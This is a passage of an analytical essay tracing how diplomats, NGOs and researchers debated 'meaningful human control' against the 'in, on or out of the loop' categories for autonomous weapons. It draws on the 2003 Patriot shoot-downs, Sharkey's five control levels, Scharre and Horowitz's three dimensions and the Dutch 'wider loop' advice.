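People outside the campaign noticed the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz and Scharre (2015) wrote that it had emerged as a major theme in May 2014, though Scharre had been sceptical of it at the meeting. He said it implied an idealised world, because 23 countries were already developing armed drones and programmers were writing code to deal with lost communications. UNIDIR reported that many states welcomed the concept as a useful basis for discussion, while others thought it needed more development. Heyns told the Arms Control Association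 that there had been "a lot of interest" in the concept, though he had recommended it to states a month earlier.

The German ambassador, Michael Biontino, who had chaired the technical sessions, gave the most balanced account. He reported "a widespread understanding that some sort of human control should always be maintained", but no clear definition of what that control should look like. Switzerland saw broad consensus on the need for a "genuine" form of human control. The campaign was therefore right that the idea had wide support. Nearly all the governments that discussed the human's role wanted to keep it, and no country vigorously defended fully autonomous weapons. But they had not agreed on the word "meaningful", and the United States, whose consent any CCW text would need, had already objected to the phrase "meaningful human control".

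When the CCW parties met again in November 2014, the Netherlands urged them to explore meaningful human control in the targeting process. France wanted more debate on the legal and technical aspects and stressed the need to clarify "autonomy". India observed that there was still no consensus on key terms. The parties agreed to hold a second informal meeting for five days in April 2015.

### Had delegates given up the loop terms?

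Delegations could replace the loop terms only if they had been using them, and in the transcripts of the Human Rights Council debate of May 2013, only the European Union used one. At the CCW meeting a year later, seven governments did. The two samples are not strictly comparable, since the CCW meeting lasted four days and many delegations spoke several times. Still, the loop terms seem to have become somewhat more common among diplomats while "meaningful human control" was spreading.

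The diplomats had borrowed only the contrast between "in" and "out" of the loop, and most of them used it to insist that a human must remain in. The phrase "on the loop" does not appear in Wareham's summaries. It would have been useful, because delegates talked a good deal about defensive weapons that fire by themselves while a crew watches. The United States said that such weapons protect soldiers and civilians against attacks with little warning, and the Czech Republic wanted to exempt air defence from any ban. Others used the word "supervision" instead of "on the loop".

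Speakers treated "in the loop" and "meaningful human control" as compatible terms. Germany and Pakistan used both. So did WILPF, whose statement objected to weapons "without meaningful human control" and a few lines later said that humans "must be in the loop" to make decisions about the use of force. Among the invited experts, the philosopher Dominique Lambert wanted a human in the loop whenever an armed robot operated, and Peter Asaro, speaking after him, asked for meaningful human control over each use of violent force. The two demands could sound the same, but a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on would satisfy Lambert's wording but not Asaro's.

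Only Belarus is recorded as criticising a loop term. On the last day, its delegate said "man in-the-loop" was difficult to translate into Russian. He described it as part of a definition that NGOs had provided, although Alston had already used the phrase in his 2010 UN report.

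## The reasons given for replacing the loop categories

In the second of its two 2014 papers on autonomous weapons, UNIDIR gave three reasons for preferring "meaningful human control", as Article 36 described it, to the traditional idea of a human in or on the loop. It said that "control" was more precise than the "somewhat ambiguous" loop, that "meaningful" stressed the quality of the control, and that the phrase implied people were responsible for the decisions in each attack. In passing, UNIDIR called "judgment", the word the United States preferred, more passive than "control".

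UNIDIR had some contact with the promoters of "meaningful human control". It held a meeting on the subject in May 2014 and thanked the participants, including Richard Moyes of Article 36, for their contributions. It finished the paper after the first CCW meeting, where 11 governments had used the phrase. The paper is therefore good evidence of the arguments for the phrase, but not of why the delegates had used it. Only Belarus is on record as criticising a loop term at that meeting, so the reasons given for replacing the loop terms come almost entirely from campaigners, lawyers and researchers.

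### Presence without control

Article 36 argued that a person can be in the right place and still have no control. At a CCW side event on 13 November 2014, Laura Boillot of Article 36 remarked that no state was likely to support an autonomous weapon with no human control at all, then repeated the line about a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop. If she was right, a rule that only required a human somewhere in the process would have settled little, because every government could already accept it.

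Article 36's memorandum of November 2013 gives the extreme case of a person who fires whenever a light comes on. In a hypothetical case closer to what an army might want, software finds 12 targets and an operator has 60 seconds to approve them, or 5 seconds each. The weapon attacks nothing without her approval, so she is in the loop for all 12 targets, and she would be whether she had half a second for each or an hour.

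Her position is less clear under Article 36's three requirements of April 2013, which were adequate information, a positive human action and accountability. She takes a positive action 12 times. Whether she has enough information depends mostly on what she knew before the minute began. If she spent the morning studying a small area, and her screen shows why the software picked each vehicle, 5 seconds may be enough to notice that one is parked outside a clinic. If she sees only a coloured box around each vehicle, she is little better off than the person with the light. Accountability is also doubtful. Her superiors can name her as the person who approved each strike, but it would be unfair to blame her for a mistake she could not have noticed, and the people who set the pace might escape blame.

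A ship's gun in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles without waiting for approval. An officer watches it and can switch it off, so the human is on the loop. The officer may know that the gun fires only at fast objects heading for the ship, that no civilian aircraft are within range, and that the gun will stay in this mode for ten minutes.

| | Operator with 12 targets in 60 seconds | Ship's gun in automatic mode |
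|---|---|---|
| Loop category | In the loop | On the loop |
| Information | Probably inadequate, unless she already knows the area well | Probably adequate on open sea without civilian traffic |
| Positive action | Yes, for every target | Yes, if switching the gun on starts the attack; no, if each interception is a separate attack |
| Accountability | Clear on paper, but unfair if she could not have known better | Lies with the officers who set the gun's limits and switched it on |

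The gun is more worrying if the two cases are ranked by the human's place in the loop, but the operator is more worrying if they are ranked by what the people involved know. The second ranking fits better with how governments have behaved, since they have used such guns for decades without much controversy. UNIDIR suggested studying the Phalanx and Iron Dome to find out why their use had not caused widespread concern.

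But the loop category shows what happens when the human runs out of time, which the three requirements leave out. If checking a target properly takes 20 seconds, the operator can check only three of the 12 within the minute. Because she is in the loop, the weapon leaves the other nine alone unless she approves them unchecked. If she were on the loop and had only a veto, the weapon would attack all nine unless she stopped it. Being in the loop therefore lets an operator who refuses to guess prevent harm by doing nothing, but only if her superiors tolerate nine missed targets a minute. They may not if they bought the system for its speed.

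### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the battery's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was heading straight for the crew. The system sent the aircraft an electronic query to check whether it was friendly and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and launched. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* adds that the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each engagement, so the human was in the loop.

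The British board of inquiry found many contributing factors. The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles using broad criteria based on missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators could not see the wider airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without a direct link to headquarters, not that the machine chose its own targets. The US Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

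The operators had a minute for one target, 12 times as long as the operator in the invented example has for each of hers. They took a positive action, but they lacked information that might have made them doubt the computer. A longer pause would probably have helped, though only because the computer would have corrected itself.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot missile destroyed on 2 April. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's research on the human side of the incidents, describes the event in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, units had put their launchers on standby so that someone could double-check before anything fired, but had left the system in automatic mode. Then the radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. A battalion officer ordered, "Bring your launchers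 to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. In automatic mode, however, a battery fires as soon as a launcher is ready, and one did. Hawley believes that the missile searched for the phantom target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the official investigation attributed the loss to operators at two batteries and a command centre who mistook the jet for a missile. On Hawley's account, the officer took the positive action that triggered the attack without intending to attack anything. Article 36's requirement for a positive action does not clearly rule this out. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) came closer to ruling it out in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, which required operators to make "informed, conscious decisions" about using weapons and to be properly trained on weapons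 designed for effective control.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they protected. But it also found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems did not share enough information with each other. The Patriot's operation was also "largely automatic" and relied on operators who had learned to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine enemy missiles.

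The board recommended moving the Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy to increase operator involvement and control, according to extracts from its classified report quoted in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). It meant that operators should be aware of what the system is doing and able to control an engagement. This is much more demanding than the usual meaning of the term. Under the usual meaning, the recommendation would have changed nothing in the Tornado case, because the Patriot crew were already in the loop. The board's usage suggests that some military specialists already took "in the loop" to include the informed control that Article 36 thought it left out.

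The word "control" did not guarantee actual control either. Hawley wrote in 2017 that for roughly 20 years American rules had required "positive human control" over systems like the Patriot without ever clearly defining it. In his experience, officials and developers confidently claimed to meet the requirement even when they had little more than "a warm body" at the console. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. This weakens UNIDIR's claim that "control" is the more precise word. "Positive human control" sounds much like "meaningful human control", yet officials and developers treated an operator's mere presence as enough to meet it. The adjective "meaningful" therefore adds little without requirements that someone can check, like Article 36's.

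UNIDIR's third reason, that the new phrase assigns responsibility to people, also looks less secure after the Patriot investigations. US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense", followed procedures and not been negligent. Nobody was charged or disciplined (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause. In the F/A-18 case, however, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unjustified, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Everyone knew who had given the orders but disagreed about who deserved the blame, and no term for the human's role would have settled that disagreement.

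The incidents also show that having human operators present has some value. CNAS notes that operators quickly regained control and halted the system once it was clear something was wrong. The conditions that led to the loss of the Tornado could easily have recurred, and a battery that nobody could stop might have shot down many more aircraft. The loop categories can at least distinguish weapons that people can stop from those they cannot.

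### Which loop, and control over what

UNIDIR did not explain why it found the loop ambiguous, but Marco Sassóli, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, gave a reason in the same year. His *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) called the distinction between humans "in", "on" and "out of the loop" relative and "therefore not very helpful". He wrote that people will always have some involvement, at least in producing and programming the weapon if not in overseeing it.

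The observation is correct, and Heyns had made a similar one when he described a "wider loop", but it does not show that the categories are useless. Most useful distinctions concern matters of degree, and the loop terms work well enough once a writer specifies that they refer to the choice of each target. The argument would also count against "meaningful human control", because control also comes in degrees and a programmer has some of it.

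Sassóli made the remark while defining autonomous weapons, not to recommend "meaningful human control". His first reaction to such weapons was to hope that they would respect IHL better than soldiers do, because a robot cannot hate, fear or go hungry. He thought it more reasonable to expect compliance from an engineer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on the battlefield. A lawyer could therefore find the loop terms unhelpful without sharing Article 36's worry about machines.

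UNIDIR's complaint about ambiguity was fair, because specialists sometimes use the terms inconsistently. Scharre's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (July 2014) defines them by who selects the specific target. By that definition, the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 had a human on the loop. A report from CNAS, where Scharre worked, describes the battery as being in an automatic firing mode, but a few pages later places humans "in the loop" for both Patriot incidents. This makes sense if the loop includes the decision to ready the launchers, but not if it means only the choice of target.

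UNIDIR found a similar gap in the new phrase. Article 36 had asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", but others were dropping the last three words. Without them, the phrase could mean control over the whole weapon system, its critical functions or each attack, so "control" is more precise than "loop" only if the speaker says what is to be controlled. UNIDIR also asked whether control was equally necessary at every stage, from gathering intelligence and identifying a target to weighing civilian harm and deciding to attack.

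Even "meaningful human control" leaves room for dispute, and it is as open as the loop categories on whether a weapon may select individual targets within a group. Before the CCW's second meeting, in April 2015, Article 36's *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on ‘lethal autonomous weapons systems’* (2015) asked the British government whether a weapon may choose which vehicles its warheads hit if a commander has designated a group of military vehicles as the objective. A government could answer yes and still believe that a human controls the attack. It could also describe the human as in the loop, because a person chose the group. Scharre's definition would support this, since he counted a weapon as semi-autonomous when a human selects a "particular group of targets".

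### When the machine is too fast

By 2014 Alston and Heyns had warned that a supervisor may be too slow to overrule a machine. This is a good reason to doubt that a human on the loop will prevent mistakes, but a weaker reason to prefer "meaningful human control", because UNIDIR listed speed among that concept's own unsolved problems. It asked how people could keep such control when two opponents with similar technology fight faster than anyone can follow, or when jamming cuts the link to a weapon.

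Calling a supervisor "on the loop" does not oblige anyone to give them more time, but if the rule requires meaningful control, an army has to slow the weapon down, find another source of control or stop using the weapon in that way.

UNIDIR discussed several such sources, including limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate. The Hague Convention of 1907 already restricted how long unanchored sea mines could stay active, and a CCW protocol does the same for some anti-personnel mines. UNIDIR also foresaw that an army might get round a time limit by having the weapon reactivate automatically whenever its period ended. Outsiders could not easily check whether a weapon beyond communications range had stopped.

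A decision made in seconds can still be a good one. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers. Soldiers who storm a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a fighter. Horowitz and Scharre considered the pilot to have meaningful control because the pilot understands the weapon and the situation. By the same reasoning, 5 seconds might be enough for the invented operator after a morning's preparation. Counting seconds is mainly useful as a warning that someone may be approving targets without assessing them.

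### A requirement that diplomats could share

In its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014), the NGO Article 36 asked for a treaty that would make meaningful human control a positive obligation, whereas the loop categories impose no obligation by themselves.

Several governments at the May meeting still used the loop terms as a rule, saying that humans must never be out of the loop. The objection must be that such a rule would permit or forbid the wrong cases. If it required a human in the loop for every target, it would permit the operator with 12 targets a minute and forbid the ship's gun. If it required only a human on the loop, it would permit both. No rule built from the three categories can forbid the operator's case and permit the gun, but a rule about information and control might.

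UNIDIR also thought that the phrase suited the people who had to negotiate. In UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the first of its two papers, the institute had observed that governments were unsure what they needed to know to make responsible choices. In the second it listed four advantages of "meaningful human control":

- Governments and the public can use it regardless of how much they know about the technology.
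- It directs attention to an aim that states may share, keeping some form of control over all weapons, so that nobody has to predict how robotics will develop.
- It is consistent with IHL, which assigns responsibility for decisions and assumes some human judgement.
- It leaves room for ethics and public conscience, which narrower discussions of law or technology tend to push aside.

The first advantage, that "human control" needs less explanation, is real but small. "In the loop" is also an everyday English expression, and a delegate can use it without knowing about targeting software. But it translates poorly, as Belarus complained, and the difference between "in" and "on" is hard to guess, which may be why diplomats rarely used "on the loop". "Human control" can also hide disagreement if everybody thinks they understand it.

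The second advantage probably mattered more. In May 2014 many governments were unwilling to define autonomous weapons. The phrase "meaningful human control" allowed them to say that people should keep control without deciding whether that meant approving each target or designing a predictable machine. UNIDIR called the concept "an approach" to the discussion and not a solution to the technical, legal or moral questions.

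UNIDIR weighed two alternatives that participants had raised at the CCW. The first was to ask only whether a weapon would predictably comply with IHL. Engineers could test this in advance, at least in theory, but the test conditions might not match the battlefield. The approach would also require reducing legal judgements to machine-readable data. UNIDIR asked whether anyone would accept an algorithm that classed every male aged 15 to 45 as a combatant. The second alternative was to require human intent behind every potentially lethal attack. This addressed the feeling that machines should not kill unless someone intends it, but left unclear whether the intent of a designer or programmer would be enough.

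UNIDIR concluded that "meaningful human control" was broad enough to include both alternatives, so their supporters already had common ground. It did not treat the loop categories as a third alternative, which suggests that by then it no longer saw them as a serious way to organise the talks. But it listed "in, on or out" of the loop among the ideas that states should compare with the new phrase if they wanted to build a norm on it.

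### The case against the new phrase

The most obvious objection to "meaningful human control" is that "meaningful" is subjective, and UNIDIR itself called it an "inherently subjective concept". Two people can consider the same crew, with the same screen and the same few seconds to decide, and disagree about whether its control is meaningful. They are much less likely to disagree about whether the weapon needs a command to fire.

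UNIDIR replied that IHL already contains terms that its treaties do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects", and that the new phrase might not need a precise definition either. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks law must define every word, but those terms already belong to binding rules that states accept. In 2014 "meaningful human control" was a proposal, and governments had not even agreed on what humans should control.

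Readers also tend to find what they expect in open wording. Sassóli, a law professor, took the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" of human judgment to mean that producers may not program machines to make the final decision about targets, although the directive allowed senior officials to approve weapons that make that decision. Diplomats could just as easily agree on "meaningful human control" with different ideas of what they had promised. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase might become "an empty platitude", or lead to bad policy by seeming to settle questions that remained open.

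In his July 2014 article, Scharre objected that a strict standard would rule out weapons that nobody opposes. He was criticising the minimum standard that ICRAC had proposed at the CCW two months earlier, not Article 36's requirements. ICRAC wanted the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and to be able to react to any change there. It also wanted active thought about each attack, enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Scharre wrote that, on a strict reading, these conditions would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. An archer cannot call back an arrow, and a gunner rarely knows everything about the place where a shell will land.

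The objection succeeds against ICRAC's wording. ICRAC's minimum would also help little with the two cases above, because the operator with 5 seconds per target and the crew of the ship's gun would both fail the condition about time to deliberate. The objection is weaker against Article 36's version, which asked for "adequate" information rather than full awareness and did not require that anyone be able to stop a weapon in flight. An artillery crew that knows what it is firing at and what lies nearby could meet this standard. Horowitz and Scharre accepted this the following March, when they called Article 36's approach to information more appropriate than ICRAC's, and then proposed their own definition of meaningful human control. UNIDIR had also cited Scharre's point when it asked whether a norm would cast doubt on existing technologies.

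Horowitz and Scharre argued that a definition that rules out uncontroversial weapons is neither practical nor likely to win acceptance. They are probably right about what governments will accept, but as a test of how much control people ought to have, their argument assumes that armed forces already exercise enough. The Patriot was an uncontroversial weapon in early 2003, and a standard based on how crews then used it would have allowed the practices that led to the loss of the Tornado. A useful standard must be able to rule out some ways of using an accepted weapon, even if it does not ban the weapon itself.

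Scharre preferred to keep the loop categories, which he called "simple and clear". By his definitions, the only weapons in use with the human out of the loop were the Harpy and the PMK-2, a mine that releases a torpedo. The categories therefore separated most existing weapons from the ones that worried people. He thought clear terms would also help armed forces recognise which new weapons needed closer scrutiny before deployment. Commanders have their own reasons to care, since a weapon that picks the wrong target may hit their own side or cause unintended escalation. Scharre noted that the Harop, a later version of the Harpy, has a person in the loop to choose the target.

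He was right that negotiators need to know which weapons they are discussing, and a definition based on who selects the target serves that purpose better than one based on the word "meaningful". But his categories are not quite as simple as he claimed. He classed a human who is "unaware or unable to intervene" as out of the loop, so someone has to decide whether a supervisor with half a second to react is able to intervene, or whether an officer who has forgotten that the battery is in automatic mode is aware. These are questions about the quality of supervision, which Article 36 had tried to address with the word "meaningful".

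### Explanations from 2015 onwards

Later writers gave reasons for the success of "meaningful human control" that its promoters had not stressed in 2013 and 2014. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2015 that many supporters of a ban had proposed the phrase because they believed autonomous weapons were unlikely to meet the standard. On this account, the phrase was partly a way to reach a ban without arguing about definitions first. This explanation fits Article 36, which openly wanted a ban, but it does not explain why governments that had not asked for one, such as the United Kingdom and Norway, also adopted the phrase.

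Horowitz and Scharre also divided users of "meaningful human control" into two groups. Some saw it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing law. Others thought it was a separate requirement, which could make a weapon illegal even if it met every existing rule. Both groups could support the same sentence in a statement to the CCW, which probably explains part of the phrase's appeal. However, Horowitz and Scharre were classifying arguments and did not ask delegates why they chose their words.

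By 2016 the term's own promoters were presenting its openness as an advantage. Roff and Moyes (2016) described meaningful human control as "a space for discussion and negotiation", because it was still unsettled what made control meaningful and how distant in time or place the human could be. In the same month, Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) acknowledged that different people were using the wording in different ways. UNIDIR had already made a similar case for a broad phrase in 2014. But in April 2013 Article 36 had demanded that the British government say exactly what it meant by human control, and had not recommended leaving the question open.

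The new wording may also have changed delegates' language more than their thinking. After four years of CCW meetings, the American research organisation CNA (2018) described a widespread belief there that human control, particularly over the final decision to fire, was the solution to the risks of autonomy. A person who makes that decision is in the loop, as the Patriot crew was when it fired at the Tornado.

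## Proposals to refine the loop categories

The term "in the loop" covers both the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had about a minute to approve a target that a computer had identified, and a commander who studies a bridge all morning before ordering an attack on it. Some writers responded to such differences by refining the categories instead of abandoning them. Noel Sharkey split "in the loop" into three levels. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz separated the loop from two other things that people mean by autonomy, and advisers to the Dutch government described a wider loop that includes planning.

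### Sharkey's five levels of control

Sharkey presented his scheme at the ICRC's expert meeting of March 2014. It sorts human supervisory control, the engineers' term for a person directing a machine that does part of the work itself, into levels. In the ICRC's printed summary, he argued that grading the human's role rather than the machine's autonomy would make the chain of command transparent and accountability clearer. He returned to the levels in a paper for the GGE's meeting of April 2018. The loop categories in the table are based on their usual definitions, and the verdicts are Sharkey's.

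| Level | Who does what | Loop category | Verdict in 2014 | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | In | Acceptable in suitable working conditions | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | In | Acceptable in suitable working conditions | Could be acceptable if the human deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | In | Could be acceptable with enough time | Unacceptable |
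| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto it | On | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Out | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The first three levels all require a human command, so the loop terms do not distinguish between them. But a person at level 1 starts with her own reasons for an attack, while a person at level 3 only accepts or refuses what the computer offers. The operator who must approve 12 targets in 60 seconds is at level 3. *Losing control of our humanity*, an article from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, lists the same five levels and objects that "in the loop" could even mean programming a mission.

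*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between two kinds of reasoning to explain why the differences matter. Automatic reasoning is fast and suits routine tasks such as riding a bicycle, while deliberative reasoning is slow, needs attention and memory, and easily fails under stress. Automatic reasoning starts first, so a hurried operator may never deliberate.

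Sharkey thought this dangerous because people who reason automatically suppress doubt and invent intentions. Someone who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may quickly conclude that they are loading rifles. People reasoning this way also fail to consider what evidence is missing, so a man firing a rifle looks hostile to an observer who hasn't noticed the wolf hunting the man's goats.

Automatic reasoning also makes people more likely to accept whatever a computer suggests, a tendency called automation bias, which the ICRC discussed in 2019. Sharkey cited an experiment by M. L. Cummings, published in 2006, on an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators working at level 3 were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. He warned that level 2 has a similar problem if the program ranks its list of targets, because a busy operator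 may simply choose the first one.

The experiment supports his worry about level 3, but it does not explain why he became stricter, because it was already eight years old when he called that level potentially acceptable. It also does not show that operators would make the same mistakes if they had plenty of time, which was the condition he set in 2014.

His use of the Patriot shoot-downs is also questionable. He offered them as examples of what happens at level 4, where people must veto an attack quickly. But the crew that fired at the Tornado had to approve the launch, which is level 3 control. That case therefore supports his new verdict on level 3 better than his verdict on level 4.

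Sharkey also had a legal argument against level 4, which applies even if the supervisor is alert. At that level the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, and he believed that this undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians.

Sharkey's levels fit defensive guns badly. In a footnote to his 2014 summary, he wrote that the C-RAM, the Phalanx and the German Mantis may be acceptable against military objects, because they do a few simple things in predictable surroundings under constant human supervision. Yet an operator with half a second to veto a C-RAM burst is clearly at level 4. Sharkey's exception depends on the target and the surroundings, which are not part of his levels. The scheme also has no level for a supervisor who has ample time to intervene.

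### Scharre and Horowitz's three dimensions

Scharre and Horowitz doubted in February 2015 that anyone could arrange autonomy in levels, since different writers' levels rarely matched. They noted that the Defense Science Board had abandoned the idea in 2012. Scharre had distinguished three meanings of autonomy at the CCW meeting of May 2014, but in a brief for delegates that November, Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, simply described such weapons as lacking a human "in the loop". The 2015 paper developed the three meanings into separate dimensions:

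- the relationship between human and machine, which the terms in, on and out of the loop describe
- the complexity of the machine, for which people use words such as "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous"
- the task that the machine performs

The Zaunkönig, a simple wartime torpedo that followed the noise of a ship's propeller, shows why it helps to consider each task separately. It ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones. The crew was in the loop for choosing the target, because they had found an enemy ship and fired at it, but out of the loop for steering, because they could do nothing more once the torpedo was running. Someone who calls the torpedo autonomous and someone who says a human controlled it may both be right about different tasks.

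The PMK-2, a sea mine in Russian and Chinese service, holds a torpedo in a capsule and releases it when a ship passes. The torpedo need not be more sophisticated than one fired from a submarine, and both steer themselves. With the mine, though, no person chooses the ship, so the human is out of the loop for selecting the target as well as for steering. Scharre and Horowitz consider the PMK-2 an autonomous weapon for this reason.

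A more sophisticated weapon can therefore leave people with more control. Better target recognition may help a missile hit the tank its user chose. Scharre and Horowitz argued that guided weapons have increased human control over war because armed forces can strike one building instead of bombing a whole city. They suggested that "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" might be clearer names than "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous".

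Scharre explained the three dimensions to CCW delegates on 13 April 2015 (CNAS, *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2015). He called the task the most important dimension and advised delegates to always specify which tasks were autonomous.

But people who agree on the task can still disagree about whether a person or the weapon performs it. Scharre and Horowitz classed sensor-fuzed weapons as in the loop, because these weapons search so briefly that an operator who fired one without knowing of a particular group of tanks would waste it. The Dutch advisers took their loop categories from Scharre and Horowitz's paper later that year, but they listed sensor-fuzed weapons and the Brimstone missile as sharing most features of the out-of-the-loop class. They reasoned that nobody knows which individual vehicle such a weapon will hit.

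Scharre and Horowitz wrote that features other than the three dimensions might matter as much or more to how risky a weapon is, including whether it can move, how large an area it covers, whether it targets people or objects, and how much damage it can do. A malfunctioning bomber can do far more harm than a malfunctioning machine gun, even if both fall in the same loop category.

### The Dutch "wider loop"

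In April 2015 the Dutch foreign and defence ministers asked two official advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, what part "meaningful human control" could play in the debate. The two bodies answered that October in a joint report, *The Need for Meaningful Human Control*. It repeated the three loop categories and distinguished a narrow loop, in which the weapon itself selects and attacks a specific target, from a wider loop, which is the whole process by which armed forces decide what to attack and how.

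Heyns had used "wider loop" in 2013 mainly for programming and activating a weapon. The Dutch version covers more, because the advisers included NATO's six-step targeting process:

1. setting the commander's objectives
2. identifying targets and ranking them
3. analysing which capabilities could be used
4. deciding and assigning forces
5. planning and carrying out the mission
6. assessing the results

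The advisers thought that an autonomous weapon moves the definitive human decision to use force from just before the strike to when a commander deploys and activates the weapon. They therefore wanted to judge human control over the whole targeting process, whereas Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks. They also endorsed the three components of meaningful human control that Horowitz and Scharre had proposed in March 2015: informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper design, testing and training.

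These conditions exclude some weapons and some ways of using them. A commander must know how likely the sensors are to misread a signal and whether civilians are present. Meaningful human control would end if a weapon could rewrite its own rules so that nobody could predict its behaviour. The advisers described a weapon whose targeting process excludes humans altogether as "beyond the wider loop", a phrase they took from the philosopher Sean Welsh.

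The Dutch advisers' definition of an autonomous weapon covers only weapons that nobody can stop once an attack has begun, so it excludes supervised weapons such as the Patriot and the Goalkeeper, a Dutch ship's gun. The advisers said their definition reflected the Pentagon's and the ICRC's, but both include supervised weapons. The difference matters because the Dutch position concerns only weapons that have no human supervisor to correct a mistake.

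The government accepted the advice in March 2016, and several parties in parliament questioned it. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), a record of written questions and answers from the Dutch lower house, shows that Labour members asked whether the wider loop created an extra category that left too much room. The Green Left wanted control to be at least "on the loop". The liberal party D66 asked whether people must still be able to intervene while an autonomous weapon is in use. The government said no, replying that selection and attack could in principle be autonomous if people had enough control before and afterwards and the attack complied with international law.

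### The charge that it permits too much

Amoroso and Tamburrini, both members of ICRAC, give the fullest criticism in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* They accept that the Dutch approach may have some use in deliberate targeting, where planners know the target's location before the mission begins, but find it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, where a weapon pursues targets that turn up during the mission.

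Suppose a commander checks an area at noon and releases a weapon like the Harpy to search it for radars. At two o'clock the enemy parks a radar beside a clinic. The state still has a duty to protect the people in the clinic, but nobody acting for it can now influence the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think loitering weapons make this problem especially serious. They also quote the ICRC's statement to the GGE in March 2019 that human control in the wider loop does not "adequately capture the requirement for human control under IHL".

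Their alternative adapts Sharkey's levels. Every weapon would need control at level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed internationally on an exception. Each exception would be an "if-then" rule specifying what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and then the level of control required. They suggest that:

- level 3 could be enough for targets that planners have already located, since the operator need only confirm that nothing has changed, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas
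- level 4 could be enough only for purely defensive weapons, such as the Phalanx, Iron Dome and Mantis
- an ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm should push the requirement back towards level 1 or 2
- level 5 is incompatible with meaningful human control

These rules supply what Sharkey's levels leave out and make his exception for defensive guns explicit. They could also deal with the Patriot's problem in Iraq, because the conditions about place include the presence of friendly forces. States could allow automatic fire at incoming rockets, except where many of their own aircraft are flying. But Amoroso and Tamburrini dropped the words "restricted time" from level 4, so a supervisor with half a second to veto an attack is again at the same level as one with a minute.

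A defender of the Dutch position could argue that it already forbids the attack near the clinic. When D66 raised a similar objection from the peace organisation PAX, the government replied that a commander must consider whether safeguards for civilians would hold even if circumstances changed quickly. It said that very few scenarios would meet this requirement with the technology of 2016. It added that every attack must be under meaningful human control, and that it could not imagine autonomous weapons fighting a whole war.

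The defender could add that planning is often the best time to think, since Sharkey's own evidence suggests that people judge well when they have time and few distractions. A planning staff is more likely to work in those conditions than an operator at a console. Ekelhof, who had sat in on the Dutch committee's meetings as a doctoral student, observed in *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) that the debate usually covers only the weapon and its operator during use.

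Some missiles, fired together at a line of tanks, coordinate so that each hits a different one. Each missile seems to select its own target, which would be level 5, but Amoroso and Tamburrini count the attack as level 1 because the person who launched it defined the mission so precisely. This concession helps the defender, who could reply that this is control in the wider loop, exercised over a small area for a short time. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not extend the concession to a Brimstone sent to search a designated box for targets that nobody has individually identified, though they call it a borderline case. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how tightly people must limit a weapon for their earlier decisions to count as control.

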